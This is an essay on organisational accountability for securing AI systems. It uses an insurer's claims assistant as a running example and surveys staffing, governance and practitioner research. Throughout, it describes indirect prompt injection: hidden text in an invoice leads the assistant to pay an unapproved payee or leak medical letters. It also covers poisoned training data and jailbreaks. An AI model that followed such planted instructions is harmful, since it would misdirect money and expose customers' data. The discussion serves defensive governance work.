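In the 2023 edition of the BSIMM, companies had one central security specialist for every 75 developers. For the next edition, Black Duck gives a total of 11,100 security professionals for 270,000 developers, or one for every 24. Black Duck's 2023 report has the same total, which includes security champions as well as specialists. Champions have other jobs, so a company that used the one-to-24 ratio to plan its AppSec team would overestimate the help available.

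A higher ratio of specialists doesn't necessarily mean better security work. The fifth of companies with the lowest BSIMM scores had 3.8 specialists for every 100 developers, more than the higher-scoring companies had. Company size may explain some of this, since even three specialists are a large share of a small company.

More recent sources are weaker evidence of actual staffing. The *2026 Guide to AppSec in AI-Development Era* (2026) surveyed 259 people involved in AppSec in December 2025, and 84 per cent had a dedicated team of at least four. Companies with no AppSec team were unlikely to be in that sample. Pixee's *What 5,197 Job Postings Reveal About AppSec Hiring* finds that large companies advertise about two AppSec jobs per 1,000 engineers and mid-sized ones about eight. Adverts measure hiring, and a company with a full team may not be hiring.

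If an organisation has one AppSec engineer for every 75 developers, and seven or eight developers per team, each engineer serves about ten teams. If each team releases once a week, she has four hours per release in a 40-hour week, assuming she does nothing else. A thorough attack on the garage payments could easily take three days. She has to ration her time, perhaps by leaving wording changes to the automatic tests and personally attacking anything that affects money, credentials or training data. If AI coding tools doubled the number of releases, she would have two hours for each.

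*Application Security Team Structure Must Optimize the Developer Experience* (Zumerle, Scholtz and Gross, 2026) advises CISOs to hire for specific kinds of expertise, embed security in development and use automation to serve more teams. Automation suits the 500 test invoices well but is less likely to produce the idea of registering an invented garage.

### Champions in data science teams

A security champion can take some of this work off AppSec, and data science teams may need a champion more than most teams do. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists, engineers and other practitioners, who described unclear responsibility for defending models and little contact between machine-learning and security teams. A champion would at least give the two teams a point of contact.

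Published figures don't show how many data science teams have a security champion. Black Duck reports that 80 of 130 companies had champions in 2023, with a median of 40 among those that did. Its definition of a champion lists developers, architects, testers and similar roles but does not mention data scientists. In late 2025 Microsoft was starting a network of security ambassadors that would include at least 5 per cent of its employees across the company. At that rate, a data science team of 20 would have one ambassador.

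### Deadlines, blind spots and uneven skill

A development lead who answers for both the launch date and security has an incentive to judge the assistant secure enough to launch. The usual remedy is a release gate, a check that software must pass before it reaches customers. This helps little if the development lead can waive it. At the insurer, the build pipeline could reject any version that pays an unapproved account, and someone outside the team would have to sign any exception.

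Gates don't give developers more time, however. *Survey Surfaces Depth of DevSecOps Crisis in the Age of AI* reports that developers spend 49 per cent of their week on security-related issues. The figure comes from a survey of 2,350 developers, CISOs and AppSec managers for Checkmarx, which sells security testing tools. "Security-related" could also cover many ordinary repairs. Even if the true share is half that, a company that gives developers more security duties will have to cut false alarms or accept fewer features.

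A harder problem is that each team sees only its own part. In the garage example, the payment tool worked as designed, and the registration page may have been good enough until somebody connected it to automatic payments. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) similarly reports that serious failures rarely come from one missing control and more often come from several gaps that attackers can chain together. Microsoft built an AI system that looks for such chains by examining a service's code, accounts, network and running state together, and its engineers confirmed more than 90 per cent of the findings. That suggests few false alarms, though it doesn't show how many chains the system missed. Such a search also requires a central team with access to everything, so offering it as a solution means conceding that builders can't answer for the whole system alone.

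Skill also varies between teams, and secure defaults reduce how much of it a developer needs. Microsoft now prevents 83 per cent of its build pipelines from downloading software packages from unapproved sources, even if the developer hasn't considered the danger. The insurer could do the same for models by letting its pipelines fetch them only from a catalogue that AppSec and the data scientists have checked. Defaults help data scientists less with their training data, because no setting can identify the padded claims in it.

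For that sort of problem the insurer might hire an AI security specialist into AppSec, to write tests for hidden instructions and help the data scientists look for poisoned records. Such people are probably scarce. Pixee found that about a fifth of the AppSec job descriptions it analysed mentioned AI, and those jobs paid 10.9 per cent more. Half of all the roles required senior experience, and only 1.9 per cent were open to beginners. If the insurer does find a specialist, developers may assume that she has dealt with security, as the head of claims assumed the security team had. She should therefore build the tests and explain the results, while the two leads remain accountable for acting on them.

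## The case for holding business owners accountable, with risk functions checking them

The insurer's builders left the remaining risk of the garage payments to the head of claims. She asked for the assistant, and her department gets the savings. A third answer is therefore to hold her accountable for the assistant's security as well as its results. The CISO would advise her, GRC would oversee her decisions, and internal audit would check that everyone had done their part.

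### Trading security against revenue

Most protections for the assistant slow the claims department down or add to its work. If a person has to approve each new garage, customers wait longer and the department needs more staff. A lower payment ceiling sends more claims back to human handlers. The CISO can estimate how much fraud each measure would prevent, but doesn't know how many customers leave after waiting an extra day. The head of claims knows this or can find out, and she can ask the CISO for the fraud estimates. She can also decide that the assistant isn't worth using.

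Incentives are another argument for holding business owners accountable. If the claims department keeps the savings while the security department takes the blame for the losses, claims will want more automation than is good for the insurer. Making one person answer for both corrects this, but only if the losses count against her. If the assistant leaks medical letters and head office pays the fine, she bears none of the loss from a system she approved. Some of the harm would also fall on customers and never appear in the insurer's accounts, which is a good reason for somebody else to check her decisions.

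Deloitte wants companies to name a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner for each significant use of AI. It also recommends a map of decision rights that lists who can approve a launch, who can pause or restrict the system, and whom to consult or inform. The CISO helps define the controls "without becoming the default owner of the business outcome". Deloitte wants one of the three owners to be accountable for that outcome. At the insurer, the development lead would be responsible for building the payee check, and the head of claims would be accountable for whether the assistant runs without one.

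Deloitte, which sells advice on such matters, surveyed 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. Only 11 per cent named legal, compliance and risk functions as critical to their objectives, which suggests that technology leaders may leave these functions out. Deloitte didn't survey people like the head of claims, so its results don't show whether they would accept the job.

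### Three lines around an AI system

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would make up each line at companies that develop AI, such as Google and DeepMind. The first line consists of the managers in charge of each product or research project. Above them, the executive who runs product development or research has ultimate responsibility for the risks. Schuett advises against splitting that responsibility between two executives because this can dilute it.

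The second line consists mainly of the risk, legal and compliance teams. The chief risk officer is accountable for the risk management process, but the first line remains accountable for the risks themselves. Internal audit reports to the board, whose directors mostly work part-time and would otherwise depend on what executives chose to tell them. Schuett suggests that auditors could also hire a red team to check whether the first two lines had missed anything.

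Schuett's first line is made up of the people who build AI, because that is what these companies sell. The insurer sells insurance, so its nearest equivalent is the head of claims, and the developers and data scientists do first-line work for her.

Many organisations already use the three lines model. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence is a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a bigger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Managers who have just passed an audit might well feel safer even if their risk hasn't fallen.

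Schuett also reports serious criticisms of the model. Companies have tended to reward first-line managers for profit rather than caution. Second-line staff can lack the skill to challenge those managers, and may not realise that they see only what the first line shows them. Schuett replies that the model's success depends on how a company implements it. That is plausible, but it makes the model very hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any failure on poor implementation.

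### How banks check their models

Banks have for years divided duties in a similar way for statistical models, such as those that score loan applicants. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on these models known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted it in 2017. Under the text published by the FDIC (2024), business units are generally responsible for the model risk their strategies create, and a model owner has "ultimate accountability for model use and performance" within the bank's policies.

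A business owner cannot approve her own model. In its 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve expected that validation would generally be done by staff who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. Suppose the head of lending wants a new credit model. Validators test it on loans that weren't used to build it and find that it underestimates defaults among the self-employed. Risk-control staff, who have the authority to restrict a model's use, limit it to salaried applicants. The head of lending then decides whether the model is still worth using with that limit. Internal audit checks the process but does not validate the model itself, according to the lecture *Model Risk Governance* (Osterrieder, 2025).

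OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) records that the agencies replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, on 17 April 2026. The new text, SR 26-2, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the agencies dropped the term "model owner", the annual review and the explicit expectations of boards.

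The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still calls for independent checking, or "effective challenge", by people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get it changed. It also recommends well-defined accountability but lets each bank decide who is accountable. Generative and agentic AI fall outside its scope because they are new and changing quickly, so a bank with something like the claims assistant would get little direct help from it. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of their concerns about AI agents themselves.

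The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced a separate framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence" following an executive order. The framework suggests that boards and senior management identify accountable executives and an owner for each use, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It creates no new requirements for banks, but *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that examiners were already asking about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations.

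The insurer could borrow one of the framework's principles even though it isn't a bank. The OCC (2026) points out that a simple agent with authority to start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. By that principle, the claims assistant would deserve close checking even if its model were simple.

Banks' validation methods need to change more than their division of duties. The agencies define model risk as the risk of financial harm from decisions based on a model's output, and validators look largely for unintentional errors by comparing past predictions with what happened. The claims assistant could agree with experienced handlers on 10,000 old invoices and still follow a hidden instruction the first time an invoice contained one. The insurer's validators would therefore have to attack the assistant as well as measure its accuracy.

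### What GRC does all day

Much of GRC's work is keeping lists and following up on deadlines. It begins with an inventory, because nobody can oversee a system they don't know exists. Osterrieder's required fields for a bank model include an owner, a validator, a purpose, a risk rating and the next validation date. The OCC framework, as Morrison Foerster summarise it, suggests recording what an AI agent is not designed to do, which data and systems it may reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. In the insurer's inventory, GRC would now name the head of claims where it once wrote "AI programme".

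The risk register lists each thing that might go wrong, with its likelihood, its cost, the protections against it and the risk owner. GRC then arranges control tests to find out whether those protections work. In a test of the payee check, somebody gives a copy of the assistant an invoice with an unapproved account number and sees whether the payment fails. Reading the design document would be quicker, but it wouldn't show if a developer had switched the check off last month.

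Sometimes a department wants to run a system without a protection that company policy requires. GRC can record an exception, which should have an expiry date because a temporary permission may otherwise be forgotten and stay in force. The 2011 bank guidance allowed control staff to grant temporary exceptions from normal validation, with safeguards such as a deadline for finishing the work and limits on the model's use. Deloitte suggests tracking the number of unresolved exceptions, the share of AI agents that have an owner, and the time it takes to revoke an agent's access.

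### One signature

Suppose the insurer's policy requires a person to approve every new payee, and the head of claims wants an exception for garages. The registration page now has a proper check, but a skilled forger might still get past it. GRC asks her to sign an acceptance of that risk. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A fake garage joins the approved list and bills for repairs that never happened |
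| Existing protections | Registration check; £500 limit per payment; £10,000 limit per new garage until a person reviews it |
| Expected loss | Two fake garages a year at £10,000 each, or £20,000 |
| Bad case | A fraud ring registers ten garages at once and takes £100,000 |
| Protection declined | A person approves each new garage, which would stop about three fakes in four |
| Cost of that protection | £18,000 a year |
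| Security advice | The CISO expects four fake garages a year and recommends manual approval |
| Decision | The head of claims accepts the risk for three months |
| Condition | Manual approval begins as soon as anyone confirms a fake garage |

Manual approval would cost £18,000 a year, because checking 300 new garages a month at ten minutes each takes 600 hours a year, at £30 an hour. The head of claims estimates that it would prevent £15,000 of losses a year, slightly less than it costs. The CISO's estimate is £30,000, which would make it well worth having. Manual approval breaks even at 2.4 fake garages a year, and nobody at the insurer can predict forgery that precisely.

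The head of claims may use her own estimate, but the form then shows that she did so against advice. GRC checks where the figures came from and whether she has the authority to accept a loss of £100,000. If she doesn't, the decision goes to the chief executive. GRC does not sign the acceptance itself, because it would then be reviewing its own decision when the exception expires.

Three months without a fake garage getting through would not prove her right, because there is about a 37 per cent chance of that even if the CISO's rate of four a year is correct (assuming fake garages arrive independently). A better basis for renewal would be a test in which AppSec tries to register 20 invented garages and counts how many get onto the list.

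### Signing without understanding, checking without testing

One objection is that business owners may not understand what they sign. The head of claims can follow the acceptance above because it describes the risk in terms of garages and pounds. If it had read "residual indirect prompt injection risk: medium", she would probably have signed it without understanding it. She needs to know what could happen, how much it might cost and what she could do instead, but not how a model processes an invoice. Her security adviser has to explain this in terms she can use and admit which numbers are guesses.

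Some risks don't translate well, because nobody can say how likely it is that an attacker will invent a new way of getting medical letters out of the assistant. It is then better to reduce what an attacker could get, for example by giving the assistant only the letters for the claim it is handling. Risk-control staff should also be able to restrict the assistant even when the head of claims is content to run it, as they could with a bank's models. She would then be accountable for her decisions within limits she cannot waive.

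The second weakness is that GRC may check documents rather than systems. Every field in the inventory can be complete while the payee check is broken. Audit may also miss the fault if it only confirms that GRC followed its procedure. The three lines can produce extensive documentation without anyone outside the development team testing the system.

Proper control tests are the answer, but GRC often lacks the technical staff to run them. It could borrow an AppSec engineer who hadn't already approved the assistant. Under the 2026 bank guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. A company with one AppSec engineer for every ten teams could spare little of an engineer's time, so GRC would have to reserve such tests for systems that can move money or reach sensitive data.

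### Committees and chief AI officers

Instead of relying on the head of claims, the insurer could give the decision to an AI governance committee with members from claims, security, legal, data science and GRC. A lawyer might spot a problem with the medical letters that everyone else had missed, and the committee could hold every department to the same standard. But each member could assume that another was dealing with the hidden text, as the departments did. A committee that meets monthly will also be slow to react when the supplier changes the model.

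In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of dilution as part of a broader argument that some arrangements make accountability for AI impossible, however hard people try. They reviewed 15 papers and re-analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals (13 technical, seven legal and seven concerned with both the social and technical sides). From these they identified 20 conditions that undermine accountability, and they then found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with hundreds of contributors.

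One of the 20 conditions is the dilution of accountability among roles, teams and levels within an organisation. The researchers assigned 23 interview passages to it, the third-highest number for any condition, but they warn that these counts don't measure how common a problem is. The interviews came from an earlier project on AI accountability in general, rather than security, and one researcher coded all the transcripts, though the team discussed the results. The study is good evidence that experienced people recognise the problem, but it doesn't show how likely the insurer's own committee is to have it.

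The findings weaken the case for business owners less than the title might suggest. Nguyen and colleagues consider dilution inside an organisation one of the more fixable conditions, and say that clearly allocating responsibility, combined with tracking, may address it. A named owner and an up-to-date inventory would be a start. The committee can still be a useful check. The 2011 bank guidance let committees control model risk while the business unit kept ownership. Similarly, the insurer's committee could refuse the assistant or set limits on it, and the head of claims would sign for the remaining risk.

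Another possible owner is a chief AI officer, whom about a fifth of the largest companies in the IANS survey hold accountable for AI governance. This executive would understand the technology better than the head of claims. But the job depends on getting AI into use, and a chief AI officer doesn't have to explain to customers why their money is late. The arrangement makes most sense for things that departments share. If claims, sales and personnel all use the same licensed model, the chief AI officer can be accountable for checking each new version, and the head of each department for what the department lets the model do. The insurer would have to write down where one duty ends and the other begins, or it would split responsibility between executives in the way Schuett warns against.

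Business owners, like CISOs, can be accountable in name only. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" for cases in which the person formally responsible has no authority to intervene. The evidence is thin, since they found only three interview passages about it, but the head of claims could easily end up in a similar position, with the right to stop the assistant but no idea how to do it on a Sunday night. The insurer could give her the number of an engineer who must switch it off when she asks, and test this arrangement a few times a year. Accountability can also fade as systems change hands, so her acceptance of the garage risk should lapse if she leaves the job, and her successor should have to decide whether to accept it.

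## Whether the people who build AI systems are able and willing to secure them

Even if the head of claims signs for the risk of a fake garage, developers and data scientists have to build the check that keeps fake garages off the approved list. If the insurer also makes their managers accountable for the result, it assumes that these teams know how to protect the assistant and see that as their job. Researchers have been testing both assumptions since about 2020. Most of their participants worked on models that forecast sales, valued houses or sorted images, before language models came into everyday use.

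### What practitioners knew

For their 2020 paper, Kumar and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person in charge of securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations. In some organisations, one person did both jobs. All 28 organisations agreed that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer did not secure their machine-learning systems. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 out of 28, apparently by adding three government bodies whose answers were unsatisfactory. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on models. Six were ready to assign staff to the problem, all of them large companies or government bodies.

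These organisations should have been better prepared than most, but their experience of securing ordinary software had not carried over to models. Ten were cybersecurity companies, most of the others worked in fields such as healthcare, government and banking, and all 28 were familiar with the Security Development Lifecycle. Many of the security analysts expected popular machine-learning toolkits to resist such attacks already, perhaps because the toolkits were published by companies like Google and Facebook. One respondent, who rented machine learning as a service, expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

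People who consider security important may still know little about it. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey run between July and October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who opened it, 94 finished, and 83 remained after the researchers excluded students. While 65 per cent called securing their models important or very important, 24 per cent had never heard of any of the four attacks the survey described. Participants who rated security as more important knew no more about it than the others. Those with more years of machine learning experience knew more, but a higher degree made no difference.

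The survey stated its subject at the start, so it probably attracted people interested in security and overstated what practitioners knew. The title is a little unfair, though, because it quotes a participant who went on to explain that the systems were mainly for research, not production, where leaving out security would be much harder to defend.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). Of these, 82 per cent claimed knowledge of machine learning, 35 per cent of security and 29 per cent of attacks on models. Twenty-four had seen somebody bypass an AI system, but only five described an attack on the model itself. In one of those cases, staff who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

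With so few known attacks, it was reasonable in 2022 for a team to worry more about phishing and stolen passwords. But some of the participants' reasons for feeling safe would not apply to the insurer. Those who dismissed poisoned training data most often said that outsiders could not reach their data. The insurer trains its model on past claims written by outsiders.

Organisations had more protections in place if they had already suffered an attack, thought one likely or had used AI for longer. Their size made no significant difference. This fits the argument that builders learn from problems they face, although teams with more protections may also notice more attacks.

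### Whose job they think it is

A company can teach people about attacks fairly easily if they think the lesson is meant for them. Mink and colleagues studied why companies leave their models undefended. They advertised their interview as a paid job on Upwork, a freelancing website, and didn't mention security in the advert so that it would not attract people who already cared about it. The 21 participants had one to 14 years' experience and worked on a range of subjects, including property prices, conference-call transcripts and military data. Each interview lasted about 80 minutes and began with the participant's background and current project, so the researchers could see whether participants raised security unprompted.

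Nearly half the participants did not know about attacks on models, and only one had implemented any defence against them. Only one had tested a model for such weaknesses before releasing it, and nobody monitored a running model for attacks. They did test their models for other things, and one participant promised colleagues a treat if they could find an input that broke the model. People this keen to break a model might also be good at testing its security if somebody showed them which attacks to try.

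The participants' employers had mostly taught them about passwords and phishing. Some participants had taken more demanding security courses because clients required them, but none of these courses covered attacks on models. Only one participant, who did military intelligence work, could recall a task in which such attacks were explicitly considered, and even in that work clients often did not ask for this.

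When the researchers asked who was responsible for security, one data scientist said there was "no person as such". Others assigned responsibility to "the security guys or the IT guys", a security programmer or web developers, whether or not these people knew anything about models. A software engineer thought the owner of the company would be responsible for a breach.

The engineer who named the owner was talking about accountability, while the others were talking about who should do the work. This engineer had also removed private information from a dataset without being asked, so the answer was hardly an attempt to avoid security work. Somebody with two years' experience can reasonably do the work and expect a person with more power to answer for the result. Several other participants said they followed the company's rules, so they may do nothing about security now but do it properly once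 a rule requires it.

Even a willing data scientist would have struggled to see the whole problem. Some data scientists did not know how their colleagues gathered or processed the data, and an engineer who supplied data knew little about the models that used it. One participant trained on the client's data without knowing whether anyone had checked it. At the insurer, a padded claim might pass from the claims department to a data engineer and then to a data scientist, each assuming that someone earlier had checked it.

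A data science manager in banking said that the data science and security teams lived in "two different sets of worlds", but the manager still relied on the security team to stop an attack before it reached the models. A customer with permission to query a model doesn't have to get past the security team, and can sometimes extract data through queries alone.

Participants also described pressures that no individual engineer could remove. Some had no time for defences because their projects were short. The participant in military intelligence thought proper protection would take three or four very expensive specialists. Another said a bank would not give up accuracy, so the security staff would have to adapt to the modellers.

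Mink and colleagues don't claim that their participants represent the profession, and 21 interviews are too few to show how common these findings are. The participants were between 23 and 37 years old and mostly men. People who look for work on Upwork may know less than permanent staff about who does what in a company. The researchers also heard only from data scientists, who may not have known if a security team was quietly testing the models.

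The results don't seem to be limited to Upwork, however. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups, most of whom had doctorates and about half of whom were managers. Four said attacks on models were someone else's responsibility, one calling them a "concern of the other teams", and seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. Yet one participant, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen ordinary criminals who had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning commit semi-automated fraud by exploiting gaps in AI systems. An insurer should worry more about that report than about most laboratory attacks.

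Boenisch and colleagues found a less severe problem. In most cases somebody looked after the security of models, but at some companies of every size nobody did.

One explanation has more to do with how engineers build software than with their attitudes. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities about guidelines for responsible AI, which ask engineers to consider how their systems might do harm. The engineers often felt that such questions were beyond their power, their ability or their job. Engineers assemble large systems from modules, ready-made parts that they can use without knowing how they work. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus argue that this splits up the knowledge people would need to feel responsible. Somebody in the middle of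 the supply chain can't easily find out whether the original data was biased or how customers might misuse the product. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), people therefore take responsibility only for the components they directly control.

Those interviews were about ethics, but the doctored invoice follows the same pattern. The model's supplier did not know that the model's output could release money, and the developer of the payment tool may not have known how easily hidden text can steer a model. Modules can also make security easier, because a developer can restrict the payment tool to approved accounts without knowing anything about the model. But somebody has to notice that the tool needs this rule, which requires looking at the tool and the model together.

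### What people do when somebody asks

What people say about their work in interviews may differ from what they do. For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues paid 20 computer science students to spend up to a day adding user registration to a half-finished social network. The students' code had to store passwords, which careful developers never store as typed. They usually add a random value to each password (salting) and scramble the result in a way that is very hard to reverse (hashing), so that a thief who copies the database can't simply read the passwords.

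The researchers told ten students to store the passwords securely. The other ten got no such instruction and believed the study was about how easy the programming tools were to use. Half of each group used Spring, a framework with a built-in component for secure storage. The other half used JavaServer Faces (JSF), which has none, so they had to build or find one. The researchers scored each solution out of 7 and counted a score of 6 or more as secure.

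| | Scores with Spring | Scores with JSF |
|---|---|---|
| Told to store passwords securely | 6, 6, 6, 1, 0 | 6, 5.5, 2, 0, 0 |
| Not told | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Seven of the ten students given the instruction did something to protect the passwords, compared with none of the ten who weren't given it. If the instruction had made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur only about three times in a thousand. The evidence that the instruction led to secure code is weaker. Four students who received it reached a secure score, compared with none in the other group, and a gap that large would occur by chance about nine times in a hundred. The instruction clearly made students try to protect the passwords, and it probably helped some of them succeed.

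Knowing about security did not make the instruction unnecessary. Of the two students who rated their own security knowledge highest, one did not get the instruction and scored 0. The student who rated their knowledge lowest got the instruction and scored 6, although their registration code did not work. In an earlier trial, some students without the instruction had the skill to protect the passwords but did not think to use it until a questionnaire mentioned the subject, when they went back and did so.

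Spring's ready-made component did not help the five students who had no reason to look for it. The insurer's AppSec team should therefore make its secure payment template the default.

Some students said they would have protected the passwords if they had been writing for a company. Naiakshina and colleagues followed this up by studying freelance developers, some of whom believed they were working for one. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) reports that the freelancers also seldom stored passwords securely unless asked to. Braz and Bacchelli saw something similar in code review, where very few participants mentioned security before the researchers did.

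Unwillingness doesn't seem to be the main reason developers fail to secure software. Wijayarathna and Arachchilage (2018), in *Am I Responsible for End-User's Security?*, gave each of 40 developers one of four security tasks, such as encrypting a connection, and then asked what the user's security depended on. Thirty said it depended at least partly on how they had done the task, while ten said it depended only on the security software they had used. Participants could also list steps they should have taken, such as testing, and many admitted they had lacked the time or skill to take them.

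However, the question was about causes, and a developer can agree that her code affects users' security without agreeing to be held accountable for a breach. The tasks also drew everybody's attention to security from the start, unlike most programming work.

The experiments support giving builders explicit security tasks, but they don't show who should be accountable, because nobody in them had to answer for a breach. Whoever is accountable for the claims assistant, whether the development lead, the CISO or the head of claims, has good reason to set such tasks. Asking for security may also achieve less with models than with passwords, because a student can look up an accepted method for storing passwords, but no known method makes a model immune to hidden instructions.

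### Developers and AI agents

Language models have probably made some of these risks easier to grasp, since people can understand an attack that hides a sentence in an invoice without knowing any mathematics. It is less clear whether builders now do more about them. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Five had come across security weaknesses in machine-learning projects.

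Professionals with a background in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. However, the two results were close. If there were no real link, chance would produce one at least as strong as that for security work experience 3.5 per cent of the time, just under the usual 5 per cent limit for significance. The figure for machine-learning work experience was 5.6 per cent, just over the limit. With 12 people, one different answer could have changed either result.

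In a separate study, the same team gave 15 students two exercises, one of which was to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot. Afterwards, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security. That is encouraging, but the students were all security enthusiasts who had volunteered, and recognising the connection doesn't mean they would build safer systems.

Professional security testers provide more detailed evidence. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM's researchers carried out in 2025 on proprietary products. One was an agent that helped programmers find and fix bugs, and the other let users build their own agents. The testers found serious weaknesses in both, although companies usually review such products more strictly than open-source software. They then asked the development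 teams what protections had been in place.

The team behind the bug-fixing agent had considered security and restricted the commands it could run. For much of the remaining protection, they relied on users and the company's existing cloud systems. They thought a user who gave the agent a problem to work on was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", but the agent could read text that its user could not see. The cloud systems had previously hosted ordinary applications, and they did not flag the attack because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service.

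The platform for building agents had few restrictions because its designers saw it as a place to experiment. They assumed that users would add suitable safeguards before putting their agents to serious use.

Eykholt and colleagues conclude that AI developers often leave security to the model, through vaguely worded prompts, or to end users who can't fully judge the risks. Their evidence comes from two products, too few to show how often this happens, and both teams were explaining themselves after a failure. The cases are still worrying, because these developers relied on users who often had neither the skills nor the information they needed. The data scientists whom Mink and colleagues interviewed mostly pointed to technical staff inside the company, some of whom might have had the skills to help.

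The IBM researchers doubt that telling developers to build securely will be enough, because agents can now fail in more ways than a typical developer understands. They want to give developers ready-made protections, such as a hardened sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what an agent can damage). A developer could add one with a simple command, without being an expert in prompt injection. Judging by the password experiment, the sandbox should be on by default.

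Neither of these 2026 papers repeats an older study with a comparable group of people, so they can't show whether builders have become better or worse at securing AI.

### Which builders could answer for security

This evidence counts heavily against making individual engineers accountable for AI security. Many of the engineers interviewed were unfamiliar with the attacks, saw only part of the system and had little say over deadlines or accuracy. If the insurer made such an engineer accountable, it would mainly be deciding in advance whom to blame.

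The case for holding the development lead and the data science lead accountable is stronger. They can assign the work, make time for it and ask the security team for help. The password experiments also suggest that their staff would respond to clear instructions. Mink and colleagues recommend assigning the risk explicitly and promoting security champions in machine-learning teams. Since a champion may lack the expertise to build defences, they also want companies to create a specialist role for machine-learning security. A company that can't afford a specialist could start with a member of the security team who understands models reasonably well.

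A lead can't assign a task she has never heard of, though. Before naming anyone, the insurer could ask both leads to explain how an invoice might make the assistant pay a stranger, and how they would find out if it had. If they can't, the insurer should train them or give them a specialist first. Otherwise, naming an accountable person will leave the model as undefended as before.

None of these studies compared companies that had made different people accountable, so they can't show whether a development lead would do better than a CISO. A new version of the password experiment could at least measure what accountability adds to a clear request. Researchers would ask developers to build a small assistant that reads invoices and prepares payments. One group would get no instructions about security. A second would get written instructions to make the assistant resist hidden text. A third would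 get the same instructions and a warning that they would lose part of their fee if a tester's invoice got past the assistant's defences.

With 42 developers in each group, the researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 70 per cent in the share of assistants that withstood the attack. Any difference between the second and third groups would be due to having to answer for the result. The experiment would not measure how well a manager can answer for other people's work, which would require whole teams and a much larger budget.

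## Whether securing AI is like securing other software

The insurer's application security team already finds flaws in ordinary software, and its developers fix them. If the claims assistant fails in much the same ways, these teams can take on AI security with some extra training. If it fails in new ways, the insurer may need specialists it doesn't have, and will face decisions that no existing team can make alone.

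In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand argue that companies should treat AI security as part of their existing security work, not as "a separate or standalone discipline". AI systems run on software and hardware and communicate over networks, so they face many of the same threats as other IT. A separate AI security department might also study the model closely while nobody checks what the model's credentials allow it to do.

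*Securing the AI Agent* (2026), a paper on testing agents by attacking them, argues that AI systems "differ fundamentally" from web applications because their layers fail in different ways and testers need different evidence for each failure. A tester can prove that a server running a model lacks a password by connecting to it. To prove that the model is vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that bypass its safety training), the tester has to show that they work consistently, and somebody has to decide what success rate is unacceptable.

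Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 experts for *AI Security Priorities* and conclude that AI security "is not simply an extension of traditional cybersecurity". They disclose that several of them work for companies that sell AI security services. Much of their agenda concerns protecting the weights of leading models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from foreign intelligence services, which is vital for a company that develops such models but matters much less to an insurer that licenses one.

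The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Gekker and colleagues want the field to build on existing security practice, and the six agencies admit that AI agents are harder to secure than traditional systems. The camps still dispute which parts of the problem are new, and that is easier to settle one flaw at a time.

### A flaw with a fix and a flaw without one

Suppose the insurer's website has a box where customers type a claim number, and the code pastes whatever they type into a database command. An attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language of such commands, and the database returns everybody's claims. AppSec finds the line of code that pastes in the text, and the developer replaces it with a parameterised query, which sends the text separately from the command so that the database can never run it as a command. AppSec repeats the attack, sees it fail and closes the case. All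 this might take an afternoon, without anyone having to ask the head of claims.

The doctored invoice doesn't exploit such a line, because a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives this explanation in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post. Vassilev and colleagues compared prompt injection with SQL injection because both disguise instructions as data. David C calls the comparison dangerous because it leads people who know web security to expect a similar fix, and he thinks there may never be one.

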